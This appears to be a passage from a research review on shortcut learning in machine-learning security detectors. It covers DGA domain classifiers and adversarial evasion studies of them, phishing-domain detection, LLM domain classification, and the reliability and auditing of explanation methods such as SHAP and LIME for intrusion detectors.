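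Piras and colleagues warned that attackers can set this value freely and recommended using fewer such features. They came close to describing a shortcut, but they didn't change the values to see whether malicious domains would escape detection. They also didn't question the strongest feature in their two best models, the number of different IP addresses behind a domain. Their benign examples all came from a ranking of popular websites, so this feature may partly have distinguished popular sites from obscure ones.

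These studies used explanations mainly to make detectors easier to understand and trust, while Drichel and Meyer considered how an attacker could use each feature and tested several of the possibilities. The problem may extend well beyond the classifiers they examined. In *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection* (2024), Cebere, Flueren and colleagues reviewed 38 papers and found that most detection methods depended on fragile assumptions.

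In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) attacked a version of the classifier that Drichel and Meyer had designed to avoid the known shortcuts, and found two more that the heatmaps had not revealed.

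## The same domain detector after its shortcuts were removed

A malware author can easily add "www." to a domain name or switch its top-level domain, so Drichel and Meyer removed both parts from the detector's input and retrained it on the rest. They measured how much accuracy it lost on a balanced test set, then ran it on a company's traffic.

### Only the registered part

To remove the shortcuts, Drichel and Meyer classify only the e2LD, because attackers can freely choose everything around it. From www.mwkwhvkdpp.info, the new classifier receives only "mwkwhvkdpp", so the prefix, the dots and the top-level domain can't affect its answer. Attackers also choose the e2LD, but with less freedom, because their algorithm has to keep producing names that nobody has registered.

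Drichel and Meyer also left out invalid domain names, since a simple check can pass those as benign without a classifier. They kept only one name per e2LD so that the classifier couldn't do well just by recognising familiar e2LDs, such as the university's own.

These changes reduced the length shortcut but didn't remove it. Benign and malicious e2LDs are much closer in length than the full names were, yet Drichel and Meyer expected the classifier to keep favouring "benign" for long ones. They considered two fixes and adopted neither. Cutting every e2LD to a fixed length would have let attackers hide suspicious characters beyond the cut. Generating extra malicious names of various lengths could have balanced the training data, but it might also have required duplicating benign names and reduced accuracy on ordinary names. They argued that an attacker who lengthens a name also gives the classifier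 more characters to use.

### What the removal cost

Drichel and Meyer trained and tested the binary network on four reduced versions of the data:

| Data | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original full names | 99.86% | 99.98% | 0.26% |
| Valid full names, one per e2LD | 96.92% | 98.07% | 4.24% |
| The same, without top-level domains | 95.42% | 97.95% | 7.13% |
| The same, without subdomains | 93.08% | 93.70% | 7.56% |
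| e2LDs only | 89.14% | 88.82% | 10.54% |

Removing the top-level domains lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing the subdomains lowered it by 3.8. Removing both lowered it by 7.8 points, more than the two losses combined. The classifiers that lost only one part had evidently made up for some of that loss by using the other.

The FPR rose from 0.26% to 4.24% before Drichel and Meyer removed any part of a name. Invalid names had barely affected the original FPR, so most of the increase must come from keeping only one name per e2LD. The classifier could no longer get names right by recognising their e2LDs from its training data, and it probably had far fewer benign examples to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. The original dataset contained roughly 600,000 benign names, but when Drichel and colleagues prepared the same university recording this way in 2024,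 its 35 million names shrank to about 125,000 e2LDs.

The TPR averaged 88.82% but also varied widely between malware families. The e2LD classifier still caught every name from some families, but caught none from Redyms or Ud3 in any of the four training runs. Drichel and Meyer expected it to detect most of the other families in practice, because an infected machine usually queries several names.

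The F1 of the multiclass network, which identifies the malware family, fell only from 78.7% to 77.9% after the switch to valid names with unique e2LDs. Unlike the binary network, it depended more on top-level domains than on subdomains. Removing subdomains affected only the two families that generate them, lowering Beebone's F1 from 97.7% to 95.7% and Madmax's from 74.9% to 60.2%.

### A company's traffic, 17 months later

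For the field test, Drichel and Meyer trained an e2LD classifier on the university's failed queries from October and November 2017 and on malicious names from the 85 algorithms that DGArchive covered by then. They tested it on 311 million benign names from failed queries at Siemens in April 2019 and on about 1.2 million malicious names that 46 algorithms generated for that month. The test data therefore came from a different network and a later period than the training data.

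When tested on each malware family separately against all the benign names, the classifier had an average true positive rate (TPR) of 85.7% and an average false positive rate (FPR) of 0.51%. Raising the alarm threshold to reduce the FPR to 0.1–0.2% would lower the TPR to 67–78%.

Four of the 46 families were unknown at training time. The classifier caught every name from three of them (Ccleaner, Tinynuke and Wd) but only 14.8% of those from the fourth, Nymaim2. Drichel and Meyer call Nymaim2 the main reason the average TPR was slightly lower than in the balanced test. The other 45 families average 87.3%, so Nymaim2 explains about half of the difference.

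The classifier's success on three of four unknown families gave too favourable a picture of how well it detects new ones. In a 2024 study, Drichel and colleagues tested a similar e2LD classifier on 27 families that appeared after the training period. Its average TPR was 75.8%, but it caught fewer than 35% of the names from six families and only 0.4% of those from Chaes. Drichel and Meyer's description of their classifier as "remarkable time-robust" therefore fits the families it was trained on better than new ones.

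### Why there were fewer false alarms

The same approach gave an FPR of 10.54% in the balanced test and 0.51% in the field test at the company. The difference comes mainly from how the two tests counted benign names. The rarity of malicious names in the field test can't explain it, because the FPR is calculated from benign names alone.

The balanced test counted each e2LD once, while the test at the company counted every name, and many names can share an e2LD. The university's 35 million names averaged 280 per e2LD. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one of ten benign e2LDs, for an FPR of 10%. If the flagged e2LD appears in 10 names and the other nine together appear in 1,990, the FPR over all 2,000 names is only 0.5%.

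The low rate therefore depends on the classifier being right about the most frequent e2LDs. Some of these may also have been in the university's data, since common software generates failed queries on many networks. Another organisation could see far more false alarms if its software made many queries under an e2LD that the classifier flagged. Even 0.51% of the company's names is about 1.6 million false alarms in one month.

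Drichel and Meyer also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates. A perfect classifier scores 1. They started with 1% of the malicious names and gradually added the rest. With all of them included, malicious names made up 0.36% of the test data and the area was about 0.66, while random guessing would give about 0.004. The area was smaller with fewer malicious names. No real network is likely to see every name that 46 algorithms generate in a month, so 0.66 is optimistic.

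Context-less classifiers were never meant to decide on the basis of one name, as Drichel and Meyer point out. A network operator can count the alarms for each machine instead. As an illustration, suppose a machine makes 50 failed queries, the operator investigates after three alarms, and errors are independent:

| Machine | Chance of an alarm per name | Chance of at least three alarms in 50 |
|---|---|---|
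| Infected with Nymaim2 | 14.8% | 98.5% |
| Not infected | 0.51% | 0.2% |

Counting would make even a poorly detected family visible, provided the classifier flags some of its names. It can't help with a family like Redyms if the classifier never flags any of them. A clean machine that keeps making queries under one wrongly flagged e2LD would also trigger a false alarm every time.

### Two classifiers in parallel

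To recover such families, Drichel and Meyer proposed running the e2LD classifier alongside the original kind, which sees the full name. The system first discards invalid names. Each remaining name goes to both classifiers, whose answers an analyst can interpret as follows:

| e2LD classifier | Full classifier | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | Probably benign |
| Malicious | Benign | An attacker may be exploiting a shortcut |
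| Benign | Malicious | The malware may be recognisable only by its subdomain or top-level domain |
| Malicious | Malicious | Very likely a generated name |

The system can also pass the name to the multiclass network to suggest which malware family produced it. A screen then shows the analyst a heatmap of each name, how often machines queried it, and which machines did so. The analyst can view this for the whole network or for a single machine. Drichel and Meyer call the complete system context-aware because it includes this information about machines, although both classifiers still take only names as input.

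A disagreement between the classifiers is a useful clue only if it is uncommon. An alarm from the e2LD classifier alone could mean that someone added "www." to a malicious name, but it could also be one of that classifier's 1.6 million false alarms. Drichel and Meyer don't report how many of those names the full classifier would have labeled benign. If it labeled most of them benign, analysts would see the disagreement mainly on harmless names.

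### Does the system maintain the detection rate?

In their abstract, Drichel and Meyer describe the system as "free of the identified biases" and say that it maintains the detection rate of the best existing classifiers. But they never tested the system end to end. They give no TPR or FPR for the two classifiers together, show the analyst's screen with made-up data, and leave testing its usefulness to future work.

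Part of the claim holds without a test. If an alarm from either classifier counts, the system catches everything the full classifier catches, so its TPR on unmodified malware can't be lower. It also raises every false alarm that either classifier raises. The e2LD classifier had an FPR of 0.51% at the company, and the full classifier had an FPR of 0.47% in the 2020 study when it was moved from the university to the company. If both figures applied to the same traffic, the system would flag between 0.51% and 0.98% of benign names, depending on how much the false alarms overlapped.

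The combined system has the full classifier's detection rate as long as attackers don't exploit the shortcuts. If they add "www." to every name, the full classifier misses most of them, and detection depends mainly on the e2LD classifier, which caught 86% to 89% in the two tests. Both classifiers could miss Redyms names with the prefix. Raising an alarm only when both classifiers flag a name would reduce false alarms, but then adding the prefix would often be enough to evade detection.

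There is some evidence that the classifiers complement each other on unmodified malware. In the 2024 study, a full classifier caught 24.9% of the names from Chaes, the family the e2LD classifier had almost entirely missed.

### New ways past the e2LD classifier

That study, by Drichel and colleagues, also attacked the e2LD classifier directly. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights and could therefore calculate its gradients. Most of their 32 attacks work in these steps:

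1. Start with a malicious e2LD and convert each character into the network's list of 128 numbers.
2. Use the gradients to change those numbers until the network labels the result benign.
3. Replace each altered list with the character whose list is closest to it.
4. Choose a length, and keep to the registration rules, such as no hyphen at the start or end.

Nineteen of the attacks evaded the classifier almost every time. Another attack skips the conversion and swaps characters directly. It got the classifier to label 94.0% of the malicious e2LDs benign by changing a single character in each.

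Few attackers would have the classifier's weights, so Drichel and colleagues searched the successful names for patterns that anyone could copy. The most common character in those names was the hyphen, which appeared fairly often in benign e2LDs but almost never in malicious ones. When they replaced about half of the characters in each malicious e2LD with hyphens, the classifier missed 99.9% of them. This may also explain why the e2LD classifier had missed Redyms, because Drichel and Meyer had noticed in 2023 that the multiclass network recognised that family partly by its hyphens.

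Many of the successful names were also longer than 40 characters, although hardly any e2LDs in the training data had more than 35. Drichel and colleagues therefore added the letter "i" to the front of each malicious e2LD until it was 48 characters long. The classifier missed 96.0% of these names. This undermines the earlier argument that lengthening a name helps the classifier, because an attacker can pad it with a repeated letter that provides no useful information. The test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the letter, though. The letter "i" was the second most common character in the successful names, so padding with another letter might work less well.

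Drichel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods alone aren't enough to find every shortcut. However, the 2023 heatmaps explained networks that took the full domain name as input, and Drichel and Meyer don't report a similar search on the e2LD classifier. Heatmaps of the new classifier might have revealed the hyphens, so the result is better evidence for examining a detector again after every repair than for the limits of explanation methods.

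### Training on the attacks

As a remedy, Drichel and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds the results of attacks to the training data with the correct label. They alternated between complete names and the altered lists of numbers from step 2. They didn't include the hyphen trick or the padding trick, but the classifier became better at resisting both:

| Test | Before adversarial training | After |
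|---|---|---|
| Names missed, half the characters replaced by hyphens | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| Names missed, padded to 48 characters | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| TPR on company traffic at an FPR of 0.1% | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| TPR on company traffic at an FPR of 1% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| Average TPR on 27 unknown families | 75.8% | 80.5% |

The company traffic again came from Siemens in April 2019, this time with 373 million benign names. Removing the first shortcuts had lowered the scores, but adversarial training slightly raised them. Just over half of the average gain on unknown families comes from one family, Enviserv, whose true-positive rate rose from 33.4% to 99.8%. The rates for Nymaim2 and Chaes barely changed.

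The classifier still had serious weaknesses. In the training run that Drichel and colleagues report in most detail, the character-swapping attack fooled it 96% of the time. They also tested names from DeceptionDGA and KhaosDGA, two algorithms that other researchers had designed to evade different detectors, without access to this classifier's weights. The classifier missed 74% of the DeceptionDGA names both before and after the extra training, and about 80% of the KhaosDGA names.

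Drichel and colleagues argue that some failures are unavoidable because an attacker with complete freedom can eventually produce names that look just like benign ones. A classifier that sees only the name should then call them benign. They also adapted their attacks to the two-classifier system and could "reliably bypass" it.

*Evading deep learning-based DGA detectors* (2024) reports similar results with the original residual network and an open-source detector called DGA Detective. Both performed almost perfectly on real malware names but far worse on names designed to evade detection, which someone with basic programming and AI knowledge could generate. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on a mixture of benign, malicious and evasive names by about 12% to 20%. Changing the loss function raised DGA Detective's accuracy by about 4% but lowered the residual network's by about 5%.

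### Detection in practice since 2024

Cebere and colleagues, including Daniel Plohmann, one of DGArchive's creators, published their review in the same year. They check published detectors against nine assumptions that must hold for a detector to be practical, and recommend better practices for each. Some assumptions are about experiments and others about deployment. Drichel and Meyer's field test greatly improved the experiments, but neither it nor the 2024 study put a detector into daily use.

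Newer evidence comes from phishing. Wong and Hastings (2026), in *Gravity Falls*, collected domains from fraudulent text messages sent between 2022 and 2025, probably by one group. The group changed its method about once a year, from random letters to pairs of words, then to names that suggested parcel deliveries, and finally to names about road tolls and fines. Wong and Hastings tested four detectors on 3,000 domains of each kind. They call their measure accuracy, but it is the share of malicious domains caught:

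| Detector | Random letters | Word pairs | Deliveries | Tolls and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (a measure of randomness) | 5.0% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Exp0se (fixed rules) | 91.7% | 1.5% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| LSTM network | 0.2% | 0.4% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| DGA Detective | 91.2% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

DGA Detective caught most of the random names and almost none of the others. The LSTM did worst on the random names, which should have been the easiest, and Wong and Hastings don't explain why. The LSTM receives the top-level domain as a separate input and may have relied on it, but checking this would require an intervention test.

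The results apply only indirectly to malware that searches for its operator. These registered domains had to persuade a person to tap a link, whereas users never see the names that malware queries. Some of the tools were also old, and the table gives no false-positive rates. The table does show that an attacker can defeat a detector of random-looking names by switching to words. An e2LD classifier could not use the top-level domain or subdomain to detect those names.

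Large language models might cope better because they have also learned a great deal about words. *The machines are watching* (Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán, 2025) tested nine models from late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, without training them for the task. On 25,000 malicious and 25,000 benign domains, the models were 77.3% to 89.3% accurate. They were biased towards labelling names malicious, and telling them which features of a name to examine hardly helped.

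Given ten examples per malware family, the models almost perfectly identified families that use hash functions but struggled with those that combine words. Half of the models had an F1 score of 40% or less. The researchers then gave the models 50,000 benign domains from the University of Zaragoza's traffic, where every mistake is a false alarm. Most models' performance fell by 11% to 24%, even with an improved prompt.

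The best accuracy is close to the e2LD classifier's 89.14%, but the two tests used different benign names. Today's models are much more capable than those from 2024 and may do better. The number of queries would still be a difficulty. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues sent the models up to 125 domains per request, and at that rate, classifying one month of the company's failed queries would take about 2.5 million requests.

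## How far the explanations can be trusted

Explanations led researchers to most of the shortcuts in these cases, but some explanations were wrong. A surrogate tree highlighted three bytes that the VPN detector did not need, and SHAP and LIME produced conflicting explanations of why the botnet detector had flagged a flow. Later studies have measured how much explanations of intrusion detectors vary and how people use them.

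### Equal scores, different features

Subasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a decision tree and a small neural network on two datasets. One contains about 1.2 million flows from a 5G test network, 39% of them benign. The other, UDBLag, comes from a collection of denial-of-service attacks, and only 0.6% of its flows are benign. They listed each model's most important features according to SHAP, the model's own weights where it had readable ones, and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the flows and measures how much worse the model does.

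On UDBLag, almost any change to the neural network's training produced a different list. The list changed with a new random seed, with batches of 512 flows instead of 256, with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and with 25% of the data used for testing instead of 15%. Yet accuracy, precision, recall and F1 changed by at most 0.1%.

Correlated features also make the explanations harder to interpret. In UDBLag, 30 of the 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. If a researcher shuffles one feature of such a pair, the model can get nearly the same information from the other, so both may look unimportant. When Subasi and colleagues removed the correlated features and retrained the models, the lists of important features changed again.

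The paper's experiments don't establish its conclusion that lists of important features have no practical value for security experts, because every change to the training produced a new model. As D'Amour and colleagues argued, models with equal scores can rely on different features, and accurate explanations of those models should then differ too. A fair test of an explanation method has to keep the model fixed. But the experiments give a reason to explain a detector again after every retraining, even if its score is the same.

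On the 5G dataset, the explanations were much more consistent. Every method ranked the same two features highest for the decision tree and the linear classifier: a sequence number and the time-to-live (TTL) value of the sender's packets. The neural network also relied most on the sequence number, followed by the TTL of the replies and the number of hops. This consistency isn't reassuring, because the explanations were most stable where the features looked most like shortcuts. nPrintML had already relied on TTL as a shortcut, and a sequence number may only reflect the order of the recording.

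### Do the top features work for another model?

Subasi and colleagues also introduced a check that they call cross-explanation. They took the three features that an explanation ranked highest for one model and trained a new decision tree on those three alone. If the tree did well, they called the features transferable. Their pass mark was a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of at least 0.95:

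MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of attacks and benign flows that the model classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of missed attacks. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing gives about 0. The choice of measure matters on data as imbalanced as UDBLag. On that dataset, a neural network trained on three features that SHAP had ranked highest had an accuracy of 99.8% but an MCC of 0.867, and it wrongly flagged 131 of the 635 benign test flows.

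Only one of five feature sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven passed on UDBLag. But the check measures whether three features are enough for a new model. The original model may have used dozens, in which case an accurate list of its top three would fail. An inaccurate list could pass on a dataset like CIC-IDS-2017, where a single feature often identifies an attack. The low pass rate therefore shows that three features are rarely enough for a new model, but not that the lists were wrong about the original models.

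Two explanations can also differ because they define importance differently. Subasi and colleagues give the example of a detector that adds 0.9 to its score if the day's traffic density exceeds 7, and adds 0.1 × H, where H is the share of the last ten weeks in which there was an attack. Traffic density is more important if importance means how much a feature can add to the score. But the score jumps at the threshold and is flat on either side of it, so the gradient for traffic density is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based method would rank H first. Each ranking is correct by its own definition, but the gradient would be the wrong choice for someone looking for a shortcut, because traffic density is the feature that can change the decision.

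### Agreement across 66 pairs

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They used UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS-2017 and its 2018 successor, and the older benchmark NSL-KDD. Their models were a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which works backwards through a neural network and compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

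For each dataset, researchers compared 12 configurations, each combining a model with an explanation method, over 10,000 flows. They measured how similarly each of the 66 pairs of configurations ranked the features, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The mean correlation was between 0.256 and 0.309, depending on the dataset. A typical pair shared only one or two of its top five features.

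These averages mix disagreement between explanation methods with disagreement between models, because many of the pairs explain different models. In one comparison, LIME and SHAP disagreed even when explaining the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.137 on NSL-KDD. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed most, at 0.971 on the 2018 dataset. But both explained the same neural network and used the same rule to choose a reference flow, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't count their agreement as independent evidence that either was right.

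Another of their experiments suggests why the rankings can differ so much. They used the rankings to discard features, then retrained several classifiers on the rest. With a version of integrated gradients, they discarded 90.5% of the features, and the median F1 fell by only 0.89 percentage points. With a chi-squared test, which doesn't require a trained model, they discarded 80.6% and the drop was 0.87 points. If so few features are enough, several different selections may work equally well, and models can differ in which features they use.

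Explanations of malware detectors have the same problem. In *Position*, a review of the difficulties, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) report that several methods for explaining a whole model had stability scores of zero on malware data. Three methods for explaining single predictions, including LEMNA, scored below 0.5. They also describe a user study in which practitioners knew that explanation methods disagreed and often resolved the disagreement arbitrarily, for example by relying on their favourite method.

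### Queries about traffic that can't exist

Some of the disagreement may come from how the methods obtain their information. LIME and SHAP run the detector on altered copies of a flow, and neither normally checks whether the copies are possible. If SHAP keeps the protocol of a UDP flow and takes the rest from a TCP flow, it may run the detector on a UDP flow with a SYN flag, which UDP does not have. Other altered flows may have an average packet size greater than the maximum, or a negative duration. Integrated gradients can evaluate the detector at a point halfway between UDP and TCP.

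A detector never sees such flows in training, so its answers to them are largely accidental. They can still change the explanation. Consider two invented detectors that use only the protocol and the SYN flag:

| Flow | Possible? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP with SYN flag | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TCP without SYN flag | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| UDP without SYN flag | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
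| UDP with SYN flag | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Detectors A and B give the same score as each other on any flow that can exist. Suppose SHAP explains a UDP flow by comparing it with a TCP flow that has a SYN flag. The score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and SHAP divides this 0.8 increase between the protocol and the flag. For detector A, changing the protocol raises the score by 0.8 whether or not the flag has already changed, so the protocol gets 0.8 and the flag gets 0. For detector B, changing only the protocol produces a UDP flow with a SYN flag, which is impossible, and leaves the score at 0.1. The score rises only when both features change, so each gets 0.4.

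Even if detector B uses the SYN flag as a shortcut, no attacker could exploit this, because UDP packets have no field for the flag.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved a general theorem about explanation methods that query a detector only about flows that obey a stated set of rules. If two detectors would answer all such queries identically, the method gives both the same explanation, provided it makes the same random choices. The guarantee no longer holds if the method also makes queries that break the rules and an answer to one of them affects the result. Detectors A and B are an example of what can then happen.

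One remedy in the example is to clear the SYN flag whenever SHAP changes the protocol to UDP. This turns the impossible flow into an ordinary UDP flow with a score of 0.9, and both detectors then get the same explanation, 0.8 for the protocol and 0 for the flag.

The guarantee requires the two detectors to agree on everything the explanation method uses, including gradients if it uses them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of two functions, f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v, with a rule that v must be 0. For instance, u could be a UDP flow's packet rate and v its number of TCP flags. Both functions return 0 for every permitted flow, but the gradient with respect to v is 0 for f and 1 for g. A plain gradient would therefore make v look important for g, even if the method never queried an impossible flow.

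The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. A useless method that always ranked the packet rate as the top feature would satisfy it.

### LIME with protocol rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then changed the explanation methods to respect four kinds of rules:

- Each value has to be within its permitted range, so durations can't be negative.
- Related values have to be in the right order, so the maximum packet size is at least the mean.
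- TCP-only fields have to be zero for other protocols.
- Calculated fields have to match the values they come from.

Their version of LIME first picks a protocol at random, in proportion to how common it is in the training data. It draws the values of fixed-choice fields, such as flags, from training flows with that protocol, and adds random noise to numerical fields. Then it repairs anything that breaks a rule, queries the detector and fits the usual linear function.

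To measure repeatability, they explained the same flows several times and compared the top features from different runs. The measure is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so 1 means identical lists. The first number in each cell is for standard LIME and the second is for the version with protocol rules:

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
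|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| 2018 successor | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

Standard LIME was perfectly repeatable in six of the twelve cases, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise that the average in these six fell to 0.575 under the rules. In the other six, the average rose from 0.31 to 0.58. The new version was therefore about equally repeatable on both pairs of datasets, while the repeatability of standard LIME was either perfect or poor. The perfect scores evidently depended on how standard LIME generated its altered flows, so they are not proof that its explanations were reliable.

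El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they changed sampling and repair together, so the comparison can't show how much the rules themselves contributed. They could have separated the two by repairing standard LIME's samples without changing how it drew them. They also didn't count how many of standard LIME's queries broke a rule.

They tested faithfulness, meaning whether the features with the largest attributions had the largest effect on the detector. They replaced top-ranked features with average values, recorded how far the correct class's score fell, and correlated these drops with the attributions. The sign of the correlation changed in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with the neural network. On the 2018 dataset, the neural network's correlation fell from 0.49 to −0.30, so the features that LIME ranked higher tended to have less effect on the score. On NSL-KDD,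 it rose from −0.05 to 0.20.

Four of the five changes were from positive to negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the protocol rules made LIME worse, because the faithfulness test has the same weakness as standard LIME. Replacing a few features with averages can produce a flow that breaks the rules, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't repair these flows. The test may therefore have used impossible traffic to judge an explanation based on possible traffic. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised a similar objection to tests like descriptive accuracy.

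A flow can follow the rules and still be unrealistic. The new LIME draws many of the fields separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between flows that obey the rules, flows that resemble observed traffic, and flows that someone could reconstruct as actual packets. They enforced only the rules, and checked individual queries only for LIME and one version of SHAP. The checks also slowed LIME, which took about 1.7 seconds instead of 0.09 to explain one of the neural network's predictions.

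### Explanations built to mislead

The errors described so far were accidental, but a supplier may want a detector to look better than it is, and an attacker may want to hide what the detector does. El-Mahmoud and colleagues review earlier work on LIME and SHAP showing that a model can be built to give misleading explanations. They also cite studies that altered inputs to make their explanations misleading, or planted hidden behaviour in a model that also disguises the explanation. Nadeem and colleagues list the explanation component among the parts of a detector that an adversary may attack. A held-out test wouldn't reveal such tampering if the model classified ordinary traffic as usual.

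An attack aimed only at the prediction can also change the explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered flows so that the neural network would misclassify them, then repaired any violations of protocol rules. SHAP's explanations before and after had an average similarity of 0.695 with the smallest alterations and 0.038 with the largest, where 1 means the same pattern of attributions. Some of this change is legitimate, since a different prediction should have a different explanation. But the explanations were little help in finding what the attacker had altered. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in about 6% of cases, compared with 15% when it was constrained by the protocol rules. Standard SHAP never ranked an altered feature first.

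A company that buys a detector often has less access than these researchers had, and may receive only predictions and explanations from the supplier. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor in this position, who collects many predictions with their explanations and checks whether they are consistent. It proves that this can take an impractically large number of queries, particularly when the input has many features. An explanation of one flow applies only to similar flows, so the auditor needs several queries close together to find a contradiction. With dozens of features, two flows are seldom that close. The paper concludes that users may have no way to tell whether the explanations are made up.

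Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the prediction, are easier to check. If the explanation is "this flow would have been classified as benign with a TTL of 128", an auditor can submit the altered flow and see whether the prediction changes. This confirms that the counterfactual is true, but a dishonest supplier could still choose true counterfactuals that don't reveal the shortcut. *XAudit* (2022) concludes that counterfactuals are extremely helpful for finding out whether a linear classifier or a decision tree is sensitive to a particular feature. Subasi and colleagues recommend them over lists of important features.

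A supplier's explanations are therefore weak evidence that a detector has no shortcuts. It would be better for the buyer to run explanation methods independently, on a copy of the model that the supplier can't change, and to keep a record of the queries. Tests that depend only on predictions, such as changing the TTL of recorded attacks or running the detector on the buyer's own network, are better still because a misleading explanation can't affect their results. The buyer should choose the test flows without telling the supplier, who could otherwise prepare the detector for them.

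Publishing accurate explanations can also help attackers. Nadeem and colleagues warn that some systems expose explanations to adversaries as well as users. A heatmap showing an analyst that "www." makes a name look benign would be just as useful to a malware author.

### What people do with an explanation

Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 security studies and found that 58% used explanations to help people make decisions, but only 14% of cases included a user study. Li and Gadyatskaya knew of only one study in which an expert had evaluated explanations of a malware detector, and it had a single participant.

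Many researchers expect explanations to increase trust. *Survey Perspective* (2025) describes the lack of explainability as a fundamental barrier to trust and effective decisions in security work. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation by having people decide whether to block malicious domains, a task close to that of the domain classifiers. They split 139 participants with cybersecurity knowledge between different conditions and measured trust, usability, perceived workload and performance.

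Users with domain knowledge reported lower trust after working with the system and its explanations. Their perceived workload didn't rise, but their performance didn't improve. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing the system's boundary between harmless and malicious made some cases seem more ambiguous.

Lower trust can be appropriate. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) distinguish overtrust, which leads people to accept wrong recommendations, from undertrust, which leads them to reject correct ones. If an explanation shows that a detector labelled a random-looking domain name harmless because it starts with "www.", a knowledgeable user should trust the detector less. But if the detector has found a valid pattern that people don't normally look for, trusting it less would be a mistake.

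If users had become more sceptical mainly of wrong recommendations, they should have made better decisions. Their decisions didn't improve, so their scepticism may have affected good and bad recommendations about equally, or it may not have changed their decisions much. The study's title suggests the second possibility. Spillner and colleagues treat reported trust and actual reliance as separate measures for this reason. To judge whether the lower trust was warranted, one would have to count how often users accepted wrong recommendations and how often they rejected correct ones.

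Explanations can also lead people to trust a system too much. Li and Gadyatskaya describe a study of advice for people managing diabetes, in which two types of explanation persuaded participants to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither type improved their performance.

*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) reported better results in a study of phishing warnings with 150 participants. It compared generic warnings with warnings that explained the signs of phishing. People who saw the explanations became better at identifying phishing, even without a warning, and trusted the warnings more. Those who knew least about security benefited most. They could still learn about phishing itself, whereas Roch and colleagues' users already had their own ways of judging a domain. Teaching people about an attack may therefore help them even when explaining a detector's reasoning does not.

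*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguishes between faithful explanations, which accurately describe the model, and aligned explanations, which fit what the user already believes. If a detector relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of it should look wrong to an expert. Developers who choose the explanation method that experts find most convincing may therefore choose one that hides the shortcut.

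For several attacks in the 2018 dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared each explanation's top 15 features with six to eight features that ought to matter for that attack. The best result was for password guessing against SSH, where SHAP with protocol rules recovered 63% of the expected features on average. LIME with protocol rules recovered only 6% across all attacks when it explained the neural network. The comparison can't show whether LIME described the network badly or the network didn't use the expected features.

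### An explanation as a hypothesis

Someone who uses explanations to find shortcuts can argue that these problems matter little, because an explanation only has to suggest a feature to test. An intervention test then shows whether the detector depends on that feature. For example, Drichel and Meyer didn't need to trust their heatmaps once they had tested the "www." prefix. On this view, disagreement between methods can even help, since each method may suggest a feature that the others missed.

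Testing the features that an explanation names works well against false leads. If SHAP blames a feature that the detector doesn't use, changing that feature in realistic flows won't change the predictions, and the researcher has lost only some time, depending on how many candidates there are to test. When two explanations share only one or two of their top five features, there will be many more candidates than a single explanation suggests. Testing them one at a time will also miss the shortcuts of a detector that can switch between several features.

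Explanations can fail to expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested attributions, explanations in terms of human concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on the signal when it didn't.

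*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It proposes comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this, using models with and without a planted signal. Such a comparison can show that an explanation contains traces of the planted signal. Showing that a person would notice those traces is harder, because someone investigating a real detector usually has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

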